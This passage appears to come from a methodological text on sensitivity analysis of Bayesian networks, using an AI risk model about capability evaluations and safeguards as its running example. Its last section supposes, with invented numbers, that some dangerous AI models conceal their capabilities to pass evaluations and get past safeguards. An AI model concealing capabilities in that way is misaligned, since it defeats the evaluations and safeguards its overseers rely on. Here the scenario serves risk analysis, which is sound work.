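Readers easily take tornado charts as advice. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses GeNIe to study why small businesses struggle to adopt "zero trust" security, in which a network trusts no user or device by default. One chart ranks three influences on financial barriers: the cost of the measures, limited budgets and poor budget estimation. Cost has the longest bar, and the study concludes that cheaper measures are the most effective way to lower the barriers. This assumes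 that a business can change its costs about as easily as its budget or its estimates. If it can't, it may be better to start with the influence that has the second-longest bar.

AgenaRisk, a third package, can draw a chart in which each bar shows how the output changes when a variable is set to each of its states, not how it changes with errors in the tables. Battawi, Mallon and colleagues (2022), in *In-Stream Marine Litter Collection Device Location Determination Using Bayesian Network*, used AgenaRisk to choose where to install floating litter traps. The network gave one site a 0.60 probability of selection. That site's bar for the hazard criterion runs from 0.47, when the criterion is set to "false", to 0.72, when it is set to "true".

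Battawi and colleagues advised decision-makers to give all four of their criteria equal attention because the bars for the criteria had the same length, 0.25. However, the permission bar starts at 0.39, which means the network gives a site without permission a 39% chance of selection. This looks like an error in the model, since the study treats permission as mandatory and nobody can place a trap without it. A reader who compared only the lengths of the bars would miss it.

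Courts could also use a tornado chart to see which evidence most affects a case. Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016), in *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, examined an attempted murder conviction that relied partly on a sound in the recording of an emergency call. The prosecution said the defendant was scraping blood off a wall, and the defence said he was rubbing his face. The researchers compared the probability of the prosecution's account with and without each piece of evidence and drew the results as a tornado chart. Where they lacked a conditional probability, they tried a range of values, which tests sensitivity to the probability tables rather than to the evidence.

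In the example, raising the chance that safeguards fail on a dangerous model from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the headline estimate from 0.33% to 0.61%. Learning whether the safeguards have failed would move it to 0.13% if they had held and to 2.96% if they had not. A chart could show either range as a bar labelled "safeguards", but the second bar would be ten times as long. Kjærulff's lecture slides, *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (2005), list sensitivity to observations and sensitivity to parameters as separate analyses, and a chart's caption should make the same distinction.

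Some tornado charts put evidence and the network's probabilities on the same axis. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020), which assesses whether a computer simulation is good enough for its purpose, ranks the evidence from validation tests alongside the strength of dependencies in the network. The validation result has the longest bar. A long bar for evidence that might have come out differently is a reason to check the test, while a long bar for a probability that someone might have misjudged is a reason to ask more experts.

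### Choosing the ranges chooses the order

Swing depends on the ranges, so whoever sets them can largely decide the ranking. Suppose the developer of the AI model narrows the range for C from 0.05–0.5 to 0.1–0.3, which still sounds cautious for an estimate of 0.2. Varying C then moves the headline estimate only between 0.32% and 0.65%. C drops from first place to third, and its bar no longer crosses the threshold.

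A critic of the developer might leave C alone and widen the range for "H if neither" to a factor of ten either way, from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is reasonable for a guess about a rare event. The estimate then runs from 0.39% to 1.24%, and the parameter moves from fifth place to second. Making both changes puts it first. All of these charts would be arithmetically correct and come from the same network with the same headline estimate.

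Even honest experts can give ranges that produce misleading bars. One may give a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true value, while another gives the most extreme values imaginable. The second expert's parameters will get longer bars even if both know equally little. Asking everyone for the same percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th, makes the bars more comparable. It also helps if the experts commit to their ranges before anyone runs the network, because it is tempting to change a range after seeing that its bar crosses the threshold.

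Even with well-chosen ranges, a tornado chart doesn't show what happens when several parameters are wrong together. Oracle's *Measuring Variable Effects with the Tornado Analysis Tool*, a guide to the spreadsheet add-in Crystal Ball, explains that holding the other variables fixed removes their effects from each bar. The bars therefore hide interactions, and their sum is not a worst case. They also ignore correlations, as YHEC notes. For example, someone who has underestimated how often models have the dangerous capability may well have underestimated how much harm it can do.

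### Percentage points or multiples

When the headline estimate is small, a linear axis makes increases look more important than decreases. An estimate of 0.469% can rise by many percentage points but can't fall by more than 0.469. For example, setting the detection rate to the bad end of its range multiplies the estimate by 1.78, and setting it to the good end divides the estimate by 1.79. These changes are almost equal in proportion, but on a linear axis the bar extends 0.37 percentage points to the right of the headline estimate and only 0.21 to the left.

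The choice of axis can also change the ranking. A parameter that could cut the headline estimate to a tenth, 0.047%, but could not raise it would have a swing of 0.42 percentage points. That is less than the detection rate's 0.57, even though the detection rate's bar covers only a factor of 3.2. A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, would put the tenfold reduction well ahead. A logarithmic axis is usually better for rare harms, where people tend to disagree by factors of two or ten. An ordinary axis is still right for comparing expected losses, because those grow in proportion to the probability.

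### Making a chart checkable

A tornado chart is almost impossible to check without the numbers behind it. For each bar, the modeller should give the exact table entry, its current value, both ends of its range and the headline estimate at each end. A reviewer with the network file can then reproduce any bar in two runs. The modeller should also state where the range came from and whether it is a percentile interval, a set of extremes or a uniform percentage that the software applied.

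A tornado chart's caption should state which findings were entered in the network and, for any variable with more than two states, which co-variation rule the modeller used. The modeller should also mark the decision threshold on the axis and list the parameters that have no bar, with the reason for each. Printing each parameter's crossing value next to its bar would help readers who distrust the ranges.

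## Changing many probabilities at once

A one-way analysis assumes that every other number in the network is right. Experts who have misjudged one probability have probably misjudged others, and errors in a network tend to multiply. Suppose the chance that the model has the capability should be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the chance of harm when safeguards fail on a dangerous model should be 0.3 instead of 0.10, both at the high end of the experts' ranges. Separately, these changes add 0.69 and 0.53 percentage points to the headline estimate of 0.469%, which would bring it to 1.68% if the effects simply added up. Running the network with both changes gives 2.97%.

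Now suppose the evaluation also detects 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%. Adding the three separate increases gives an estimate of 2.05%, while the network gives 5.66%.

The gap arises because each error increases the effect of the others. The chance of harm when safeguards fail on a dangerous model affects the estimate only if the unflagged model is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 5.26% with the original numbers but 18.2% when P(C) is 0.5, so the same error in the harm probability adds 1.82 percentage points instead of 0.53. Multiplying the separate effects gets closer than adding them, but still gives only 2.45% for the two changes and 4.37% for all three.

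### Functions of two or more parameters

With one parameter, the headline estimate is one straight line divided by another. With two parameters x and y from different tables, a product term appears in both:

(c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy) / (d₀ + d₁x + d₂y + d₃xy)

Writing c for P(C) and h for the chance of harm when the capability is present and the safeguards fail, the function for the example is

headline estimate = (0.00171 − 0.00071c + 0.1ch) / (0.9 − 0.7c)

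Several of the eight constants are zero because h has no effect on the chance that a model goes unflagged. The term 0.1ch is the interaction between c and h, which simple addition leaves out.

*Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues) draws such a function as a contour map, where each line connects the pairs of values that give the same output. The most useful line for a decision is the one at the threshold. For a threshold of 1%, that line is h = 0.0729/c − 0.0629. If only one value changed, c would have to reach 0.448 or h would have to reach 0.302, but c = 0.3 and h = 0.18 are enough together. If the detection rate is also 0.7 instead of 0.8, h has to reach only 0.123.

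The general function of n parameters has a term for every subset of them, so the numerator and denominator can each have up to 2ⁿ constants, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ in all. That is 1,024 constants for the nine parameters in the example and more than two billion for thirty. Van der Gaag and colleagues add that the results for more than two parameters are very hard to picture.

### Changes within one table

The number of constants grows much more slowly if all the parameters come from the same table. Any full combination of states uses only one row of that table, so entries from different rows never multiply each other. The numerator and denominator then need only n + 1 constants each.

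Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use this to find changes to a whole table that would bring an output to a required level, with about as much computation as a one-way analysis. Many combinations of changes usually work, so their program reports the one that disturbs the network least, as measured by the largest change in log-odds. In that solution, the log-odds of every relevant entry change by the same amount. Including another table multiplies the computation by roughly the number of entries in that table.

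One of their examples is a network that gives a 90% probability of pregnancy after a positive blood test and a negative urine test. Suppose the user wants tests good enough to raise this to 95%. Changing one number would mean cutting the blood test's false-positive rate from 10% to 5%. Changing both of that test's error rates would mean cutting the false-positive rate to 5.8% and the false-negative rate from 30% to 19.1%.

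Sometimes a target can be reached only by changing several probabilities together. In the fire alarm network, with smoke visible and people leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's probability table can lower this to 1%. Changing the whole table can, but the odds of the entries have to move by a factor of about ten, so errors in the table probably don't explain the difference.

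The evaluation's table in the running example is more worrying. Changing the detection rate alone to 0.5 gives a headline estimate of 0.84%, and changing the false-alarm rate alone to 0.3 gives 0.54%. Making both changes, which are within the experts' ranges, gives 0.995%, almost exactly the threshold.

These two effects are not quite additive either. Adding the separate increases predicts 0.91%. Bolt and Renooij (2014), in *Local Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Multiple Simultaneous Parameter Shifts*, state that parameters from a single table have no synergistic effect. That is right when the denominator, the probability of the finding, is constant, as it is for the entries in H's table. When the parameters also change that probability, dividing by it creates an interaction even without a product term.

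### Moving in the steepest direction

Bolt and Renooij's main proposal is a cheap way to study small changes in many parameters. At the current values, the slope for any joint shift depends only on the one-way slopes. The steepest direction moves each parameter in proportion to its own slope, and the slope in that direction is

√(sum of the squared one-way slopes)

Once the direction is fixed, all the parameters depend on a single number, the distance they have moved. If they come from m tables, describing the resulting curve takes only 2(m + 1) constants, however many parameters there are. Bolt and Renooij use this to adjust a small medical network that gives a brain tumour a probability of 0.76, when it should be at least 0.80. Moving the two most influential parameters together corrects this with small changes, from 0.05 to 0.061 and from 0.10 to 0.089.

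The method works less well for rare harms, because it measures every change in percentage points. In the running example, the slope for the chance of harm when the capability is absent and the safeguards hold is nine times the next largest. Moving in the steepest direction until the estimate reaches 1% raises that parameter from 0.001 to about 0.0071 but P(C) only from 0.2 to 0.2001, which is almost the same as changing the first parameter alone.

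Bolt and Renooij suggest, as future work, tying parameters together by their log-odds. In the example, this gives a much more informative result. Multiplying the odds of every parameter by 1.36 in the direction that raises the estimate moves P(C) from 0.2 to 0.25, the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.75, h from 0.10 to 0.13, and the other six by similar proportions. This raises the headline estimate to just over 1%. No expert could rule out errors of this size, so the decision is safe only if the errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

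### Why searching for bad combinations is hard

Parameter tuning is the problem of deciding whether any values of a chosen set of parameters would bring the output to a given level. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (Kwisthout and van der Gaag, 2008) proves that this problem is NP^PP-complete. A proposed solution to an ordinary NP problem is easy to check, but checking proposed parameter values requires computing a probability in the network, which can take exponentially long when the variables are densely connected.

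The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to set some of a formula's variables so that the formula is true for at least half of the possible settings of the rest. Each logical operator becomes a node, and the parameters to tune are the probabilities that the variables being set are true. A fast tuning method would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Tuning is still NP-complete in networks with at most one path between any two variables, even though probabilities in these networks are easy to compute. Restricting the number of tables isn't enough either if the network's probabilities are hard to compute. Kwisthout and van der Gaag conclude that tuning is practical only when probabilities are easy to compute and there are few parameters to tune.

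These are worst-case results, and small risk models can still be analysed. Each parameter's curve only rises or only falls, so the highest estimate within a set of ranges occurs with every parameter at one end of its range. Six parameters give 64 combinations of ends, which a computer can try almost instantly, but thirty give more than a billion. In the example, varying all six parameters together across their tornado chart ranges gives headline estimates from 0.12% to 10.3%, whereas the longest single bar reached only 1.16%.

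That worst case may be extremely unlikely. If each of the six parameters had a 10% chance of lying beyond the bad end of its range, and the errors were independent, the chance that all six did would be one in a million. To judge how much the combinations that produce high risk estimates matter, the analyst has to assign them probabilities.

### Sharing out the variance

An uncertainty analysis shows how widely the headline estimate varies, but not where that variation comes from. Van der Gaag and colleagues run one on their example network and find that the estimate's distribution has a longer tail on the high side. They also warn against using bell-shaped distributions for probabilities near zero, because many draws will be negative and discarding them biases the parameter upwards. A risk model with many very small probabilities therefore needs distributions that stay between 0 and 1.

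A small example shows how to find the source of the spread. Suppose that, after the unflagged evaluation, the analyst considers three possible values for each of c and h, with weights in brackets, and treats c and h as independent. The other seven parameters stay fixed.

| | h = 0.02 (0.25) | h = 0.10 (0.65) | h = 0.30 (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 (0.3) | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| c = 0.2 (0.6) | 0.26% | 0.47% | 0.996% |
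| c = 0.5 (0.1) | 0.43% | 1.16% | 2.97% |

If the analyst chose the weights before the evaluation, they would need updating before use. An unflagged result is more likely when the capability is rare, so it is evidence for the lower values of c.

The average estimate is 0.473%, with a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points and a 7.5% chance of exceeding 1%. Sobol indices divide the variance, the square of that standard deviation, among the parameters. The first-order index of a parameter X is

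Var(average estimate given X) / Var(estimate)

The row averages, which show the effect of c, are 0.25%, 0.47% and 1.16%, and their variance is 47% of the total variance. The variance of the column averages, which show the effect of h, is 30% of the total. The other 23% comes from the interaction between c and h, because the effect of each parameter depends on the value of the other.

A parameter's total index includes its interactions with other parameters. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other parameter. It is 70% for c and 53% for h. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between c and h.

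The first-order and total indices help with different choices. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, distinguish choosing which parameter to learn about first from choosing which ones to fix at a single value. With independent parameters, a high first-order index is a reason to investigate a parameter, since it gives the expected fall in variance from learning the parameter exactly. If the total index is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix the parameter. A low first-order index doesn't justify this, because the parameter may matter a great deal in combination with others.

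Even the expected fall in variance is only an average. If research established that c is 0.5, the standard deviation would rise from 0.36 to 0.68 percentage points, because uncertainty about h would matter much more.

### Sobol indices for a whole network

Sampling can estimate these indices for more parameters. One common method draws two complete sets of values, copies one parameter from the first set into the second and measures how closely the two outputs agree. This can take many runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) needed tens of thousands of runs for reliable results from a ten-parameter model of material strength, unless they first fitted a fast approximation to it. Small Bayesian networks run so quickly that the number of runs is rarely an obstacle.

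Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli developed a method that avoids random sampling in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*. For each uncertain table entry, the method adds a variable to the network whose states are the entry's possible values. This new variable becomes a parent of the variable whose table contains the entry, and the other entries in the same row adjust by proportional co-variation. Uncertainty about parameters then has the same form as any other uncertainty in the network, so ordinary inference can compute the variances.

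Each extra parent multiplies the size of a variable's table. In the main test, one variable had 21 parents because its table had 18 uncertain entries. The method stores this enormous table without writing it out in full, using a chain of small arrays that reproduce its entries when multiplied together. With 55 uncertain parameters, the whole network needed only 12,783 stored numbers.

That test used a network of 15 variables and 588 parameters built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about COVID-19. The output was the probability that a respondent expected serious economic consequences for their country. The rank correlation between sensitivity values and Sobol indices was 0.51 for first-order indices and 0.46 for total indices, where 1 means identical rankings. The parameter with the second-highest sensitivity value, 0.168, had Sobol indices of about 0.0001. Another parameter had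 a total index almost 14 times its first-order index, so nearly all its influence came through interactions with other parameters.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli also tested seven other networks, including ALARM and a network for liver disease. The largest gap between a total and a first-order index averaged 0.15 in the liver network and less than 0.1 in the others. Average computing times ranged from about a third of a second to 13 seconds.

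These results are good evidence that slopes can mislead, but part of the disagreement comes from the distributions the researchers chose. They gave every uncertain parameter a variance of 0.02, whatever its value. One of the 20 highest-ranked parameters in the survey network has a value of 0.021. A beta distribution with that average and variance is almost always close to 0 and very occasionally close to 1, which isn't what most experts mean by being unsure about a probability of 2%. For a parameter of 0.001, a variance of 0.02 is impossible. A modeller of rare harms could still use the method, but would have to ask experts for a separate distribution for each parameter.

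### Shapley effects

Total indices count interactions more than once, and first-order indices leave them out. Shapley effects divide the whole variance among the uncertain parameters in shares that add up to 100%. They are based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members. In this case, the parameters are the members and explained variance is the earnings.

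The calculation assumes that the analyst learns the parameters one at a time. In the example, learning c first explains 47% of the variance, and learning h afterwards explains the other 53%. In the opposite order, h explains 30% and c explains 70%. Averaging over the two orders gives c a share of about 58% and h about 42%. When the parameters are independent, this is the same as splitting each interaction equally between the parameters involved.

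A Shapley effect is a sensible way to report how much each parameter contributes, but it is less useful for deciding what to study next. Learning c would remove 47% of the variance on average, but its Shapley effect is 58% because it includes half of the interaction between c and h. Iooss and Prieur make this point about choosing research priorities, though they think a Shapley effect near zero is good grounds for fixing a parameter.

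Another drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that the definition requires the explained variance for every non-empty subset of the parameters, which is more than a billion subsets for thirty parameters. Software usually samples some of the possible orderings of the parameters instead.

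### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, objects to summarising uncertainty by its variance. Variance is enough if the output is normally distributed or the decision-maker's preferences have a particular quadratic form. Otherwise, the best decision can differ between two distributions with the same variance.

His alternative, delta, compares whole distributions. One curve shows the distribution of the output with everything uncertain, and a second shows it with one parameter fixed. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the possible values of the parameter. It is 0 if the output is independent of the parameter, and it can't exceed 1. Stretching the output scale, for example by taking logarithms, leaves delta unchanged.

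Borgonovo compared delta with variance-based measures on a standard test function and on a probabilistic risk assessment from the 1980s. The same parameters ranked as least important under both kinds of measure, but the order of the most important ones differed. An analyst who only wants to discard irrelevant parameters can probably use either. To identify the most important parameter, the analyst should choose the measure based on the decision being made.

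*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that delta, unlike variance, doesn't split into separate effects and interactions. Delta also measures how little two distributions overlap and ignores how far apart they are. The three-point example is an extreme case. All nine possible estimates are different, so delta depends only on the weights (0.54 for c and 0.505 for h) and would be the same if the worst estimate were 97% instead of 2.97%. Delta is more informative with smooth distributions, but it still gives little weight to a disaster with a small probability.

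### When the parameters are correlated

So far we have treated c and h as independent, but they may not be if the same expert misjudged both. The following weights keep the beliefs about each parameter on its own the same, but make high values of c and h more likely to occur together.

| | h = 0.02 | h = 0.10 | h = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| c = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
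| c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Accounting for dependence between the two parameters raises the chance that both are at their highest values from 1% to 5%. The average estimate rises from 0.47% to 0.56%, and the standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.60 percentage points. An analyst who assumed independence would have missed this extra risk even if they judged each parameter correctly on its own.

The Sobol indices also can no longer be read as shares of the variance. The first-order indices are now 72% for c and 65% for h, which add up to 137% because learning either parameter also reveals something about the other. The total indices are only 35% and 28%, since little uncertainty remains about one parameter once the other is known. If the parameters were independent, a total index could not be lower than its first-order index. The Shapley effects are now 54% and 46%, and still add up to 100%.

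When inputs are correlated, though, an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model never uses it. Iooss and Prieur give the example of a model with two inputs whose output is simply the first. If the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the unused second input gets a Shapley effect of 0.8²/2 = 32%. Learning its value helps predict the output, but changing it would not change the output. The total index shows this difference, since it is zero for the unused input.

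Delta is well defined under correlation but has the same ambiguity. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's method requires independent parameters, so it can't treat two entries in the same row of a table as separately uncertain. Yes/no variables avoid that problem, but the method also excludes correlations between tables, such as those caused by one optimistic expert answering every question. One solution is to calculate a single index for each group of related parameters. That keeps the variance shares meaningful if the groups are independent, but it doesn't show which parameter in a group matters. It is sometimes better to model the common cause, for instance by adding a variable for the expert's optimism and letting several parameters depend on it.

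### When a few bad combinations dominate

Variance is calculated from squared distances from the average, so rare high estimates can dominate it. In the independent example, the estimate of 2.97% has a probability of 1% but accounts for 48% of the variance. The shares of 47%, 30% and 23% therefore depend heavily on how likely the analyst thinks the combination that produces this estimate is. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that variance contains no information about asymmetry or tails, and that it is a complete description only for a normal distribution.

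Taking the logarithm of the headline estimate reduces the influence of extreme values. The shares become 56% for c, 38% for h and only 6% for the interaction. Both sets of shares are correct, and the right scale depends on the decision, as it does for the axis of a tornado chart.

The choice matters more when the tail is heavier. Owen and Prieur derive the Shapley effects for an output that is the exponential of a weighted sum of two normal inputs, a common model for quantities that vary by large factors. Suppose the inputs are independent and equally uncertain, with weights of 8 and 1. On a logarithmic scale, the first input accounts for 64/65 of the variance, or 98%. On the original scale, its Shapley effect is only 68% of the variance. Almost all the variance on that scale comes from rare cases in which both inputs are high, and much of it counts as an interaction, which the Shapley effects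 split equally between the two inputs.

If the decision depends on a threshold, the analyst can measure what affects the chance of crossing it. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) does this by applying delta to whether the output exceeds a limit. With independent parameters and a 1% threshold, this version of delta is 0.135 for c and 0.038 for h, so c is far more important by this measure. Lowering the threshold to 0.99% makes the two values almost equal, at 0.123 and 0.113, because the estimate for c = 0.2 and h = 0.30 is 0.996%, which lies between the two thresholds.

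## Testing whether an arc drives the estimate

The calculations so far kept the arcs fixed and changed only the numbers in the tables. This can't reveal a missing arc, such as one from the evaluation to the safeguards, because S's table has no separate entries for different evaluation results. In a review of uncertainty in Bayesian networks, Rohmer takes the arcs as settled and covers only the tables, so a modeller could follow all the review's advice without testing the arcs.

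An arc that is already in the network is easier to test. The arc C→S has no effect if the two rows of S's table are identical, so deleting it is the same as making those rows match. *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal* (Renooij, 2010) therefore treats deletion as a simultaneous change to entries in one table, which sensitivity functions can already handle.

### Deleting an arc

To delete an arc, the analyst has to choose the numbers that replace the rows. The standard choice is to average over the removed parent. Van Engelen (1997), in *Approximating Bayesian belief networks by arc removal*, did this to speed up computation, removing arcs subject to a limit on the error in the network's probabilities. In the example, safeguards fail on 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 of all models, so both rows become 0.18:

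P(H | C) = 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0262

P(H | not C) = 0.18 × 0.01 + 0.82 × 0.001 = 0.00262

Deleting the arc lowers the headline estimate by 18% after an unflagged evaluation, from 0.469% to 0.386%. After a flagged evaluation, when the model has a two-thirds chance of having the capability, deleting the arc lowers the estimate by about half, from 3.73% to 1.83%.

The arc matters because it makes dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards tend to occur together, and harm is most likely when they do. Deleting it sets the safeguard failure rate to 0.18 for dangerous and harmless models alike. For an unflagged model, lowering the rate on dangerous models from 0.5 to 0.18 takes 0.152 percentage points off the estimate, but raising the rate on harmless models from 0.1 to 0.18 adds back 0.068 points, almost half of the reduction. For a flagged model, the same changes subtract 1.92 points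 and add 0.02. Before anyone runs the evaluation, deleting the arc lowers the estimate from 1.252% to 0.734%, which is below the 1% threshold.

Choi, Chan and Darwiche (2005), in *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion*, warn that a simplified network can look accurate before any findings and be badly wrong afterwards. They therefore weight the rows by the parent's probabilities given the findings. After a flag, this weighting gives a failure rate of 0.367 and an estimate of 3.01%, much closer to the original 3.73%. But after an unflagged evaluation, it gives a rate of 0.121 and an estimate of 0.308%, which is further from the original 0.469% than the simple average was.

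They reasoned that an arc should be fairly safe to delete when the findings almost settle the parent's state, but they also found exceptions where the error has no limit. After an unflagged evaluation, the capability is about 95% likely to be absent, but most of the remaining risk lies in the other 5%. Choi and Darwiche (2006), in *A Variational Approach for Approximating Bayesian Networks by Edge Deletion*, add an artificial observation to replace the evidence that the parent would have received through the deleted arc. That doesn't help here, because nobody has observed the safeguards or the harm. These methods are designed to approximate the whole distribution, and a rare disaster is a very small part of it.

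Renooij suggests calculating the output for every possible replacement value instead of choosing one in advance. If x is the chance that safeguards fail on any model, dangerous or not,

headline estimate if unflagged = 0.00147 + 0.01326x

headline estimate if flagged = 0.007 + 0.063x

Reproducing the original estimate requires x = 0.243 for an unflagged model and x = 0.481 for a flagged one. No single failure rate gives both estimates, so a modeller using the network for both kinds of model should keep the arc. The arc is not crucial to the decision about an unflagged model, however, because without it the estimate reaches 1% only if safeguards fail on 64% of all models.

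### Link strength

Rerunning the network after each deletion is easy in a small model, but researchers have also looked for measures of an arc's strength that need less computation. *Link Strength in Bayesian Networks* (Boerlage, 1992) bases one such measure on the largest change in a child's probability that can result from learning its parent's state. For C→S, that change is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Boerlage suggested drawing stronger arcs as thicker lines, and GeNIe now has a similar display.

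*Using Mutual Information to Determine Relevance in Bayesian Networks* (Nicholson and Jitnah, 1998) uses mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. *Measuring Connection Strengths and Link Strengths in Discrete Bayesian Networks* (Ebert-Uphoff) distinguishes the connection between two variables along all paths from the strength of a single arc. Conditional mutual information can measure an arc's strength as the average reduction in uncertainty about the child from learning the parent when the child's other parents are already known.

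If an analyst deletes an arc by averaging, as Van Engelen did, the conditional mutual information equals the divergence between the old and new distributions over all the variables, before any findings are entered. It doesn't measure how much of that divergence affects the headline estimate. The following table compares both measures with the effect of deleting each arc in the example by averaging.

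| Arc deleted | Largest change in child's probability | Mutual information (bits) | Headline if unflagged | Headline if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.469% | 3.73% |
| C→E | 0.7 | 0.275 | 1.252% | 1.252% |
| C→S | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.386% | 1.83% |
| C→H | 0.09 | 0.0071 | 0.911% | 2.33% |
| S→H | 0.09 | 0.0077 | 0.469% | 3.73% |

C→H is far weaker than C→S on both measures, but deleting C→H nearly doubles the estimate for an unflagged model. Deleting S→H, which is about as strong as C→H, changes neither estimate. This is because averaging over S preserves the chance of harm for models with and without the capability, and the evaluation provides information only about the capability.

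The arc S→H still matters. Without it, the network implies that better safeguards would not prevent any harm, and the estimate for an unflagged model whose safeguards are found to have failed is 1.34% instead of 2.96%. An analyst therefore needs to test an arc against each decision and each set of findings for which people will use the network.

Arcs into H look weak partly because harm is rare. Boerlage illustrates the problem with two forecasting errors of about 0.01. Estimating the chance of rain as 0.61 when it should be 0.60 is harmless, but estimating the monthly chance of a severe flood as 0.0001 when it should be 0.01 could lead someone to build a house that a flood will probably destroy within about ten years. Boerlage therefore also defined strength by the change in log-odds. On that scale, C→H and S→H each score 2.40 and C→S scores 2.20, so the arcs into H now rank above C→S. Log-odds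 are better for rare harms, but they still can't distinguish C→H from S→H.

### The diameter of a table

In *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, Leonelli, Smith and Wright prefer absolute differences. They measure the distance between two rows of a table by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. For a yes/no variable, this is the absolute difference between the two rows' probabilities of "yes". The diameter of a table is the largest distance between any two rows. It ranges from zero, when the child is independent of its parents, to one. To measure the strength of a single arc, they compare only rows in which the other parents have the same states, and take the largest distance.

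The diameter limits how far an error can spread. If Y's table is right but the distribution of its parent X is wrong,

error in Y's distribution ≤ diameter of Y's table × error in X's distribution

where both errors are total variation distances. If P(C) should be 0.3 instead of 0.2, for example, the chance that safeguards fail changes by at most 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Along a chain of variables, the diameters multiply. Leonelli, Smith and Wright illustrate this with a textbook network about the causes of breathlessness. The diameter is 0.09 for lung cancer given smoking, 1 for a variable recording whether the patient has either lung cancer or tuberculosis, and 0.93 for the chest X-ray. An error in the probability of smoking can therefore reach the X-ray result at no more than 0.09 × 1 × 0.93, or about 8%, of its original size.

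Unlike most methods, the diameter lets a modeller question an arc before anyone has filled in the tables. Experts give the child's probabilities in the best and worst cases, and if these are close together, the modeller may not need to ask them for the rest. This could save a lot of time in a large AI risk model.

The bound is much less useful for rare harms. Deleting C→S changes S's probability by at most 0.4, and the diameter of H's table is 0.099, so the bound limits the change in the pre-evaluation chance of harm to 4 percentage points. The actual change is 0.52 points, on an estimate of 1.252%. The effect of deleting C→S also differs greatly depending on whether the evaluation flags the model, but the diameter of S's table is 0.4 in both cases.

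Leonelli, Smith and Wright argue that measures based on logarithms or ratios depend too heavily on small probabilities, which often have little effect on a decision. That may be true in business, but in a model of catastrophic risk the small probabilities are the output. Their second example shows the danger of deleting weak arcs automatically. In a network with 15 variables and 38 arcs, built from a survey of Italian companies, the two weakest arcs were the ones leading into revenue growth, the variable the analysis was meant to explain.

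### Do weak arcs matter in practice?

Experiments on real data suggest that many arcs can be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Oniśko and Druzdzel built networks from six medical datasets, removed arcs in steps of 10% and re-estimated the probability tables from the data each time. Removing half the arcs lowered the share of correct diagnoses by only a few percentage points. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Costs and Benefits of Simplifying Bayesian Networks*, Ratnapinda and Druzdzel (2014) found that six other networks were about as accurate without the weakest 20% of their arcs. Removing more arcs reduced accuracy sharply, which they attributed to the loss of arcs close to the predicted variable.

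These experiments measured how often the most likely answer was correct, and that score can stay high after arcs are removed if one answer is common. One of the medical networks was still right 78% of the time after losing every arc, because it always chose the most common diagnosis. In the running example, a network that always predicted "no harm" would be right almost 99% of the time. The researchers could also use data to adjust the remaining tables after each deletion, which nobody can do for a disaster that has never happened. Their results therefore support simplifying a classifier, but they are weak grounds for ignoring disputed arcs in a risk model.

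### Arcs nobody drew

Testing a missing arc requires new numbers. Adding E→S to the example gives S's table four rows instead of two. Suppose a flag leads developers to strengthen the safeguards, so that they fail half as often as on unflagged models of the same kind. If the original failure rates of 0.5 and 0.1 described unflagged models, the headline estimate stays at 0.469%. If they were averages over all models, the rates for unflagged models must be higher, at 0.83 and 0.105, and the estimate rises to 0.632%. Adding the arc reveals that the original question put to the experts was ambiguous, because it didn't say whether the models had passed the evaluation.

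Two variables may also be related because they share a cause that the modeller left out. For example, some dangerous models might conceal what they can do, which would help them both pass the evaluation and get past the safeguards. The invented numbers below describe models with the capability.

| | Share of dangerous models | Evaluation flags the model | Safeguards fail | Harm if safeguards fail |
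|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals | 20% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Does not conceal | 80% | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Average | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The averages are the same as in the original network, with harm averaged over models whose safeguards have failed, 36% of which conceal. But 80% of the dangerous models that pass the evaluation conceal, and the headline estimate rises from 0.469% to 1.14%, above the threshold. Even if an expert had judged all nine original parameters perfectly, the decision would still be wrong. The evaluation and the safeguards themselves fail together here, which is different from correlated parameters, where one expert's mistakes affect several tables.

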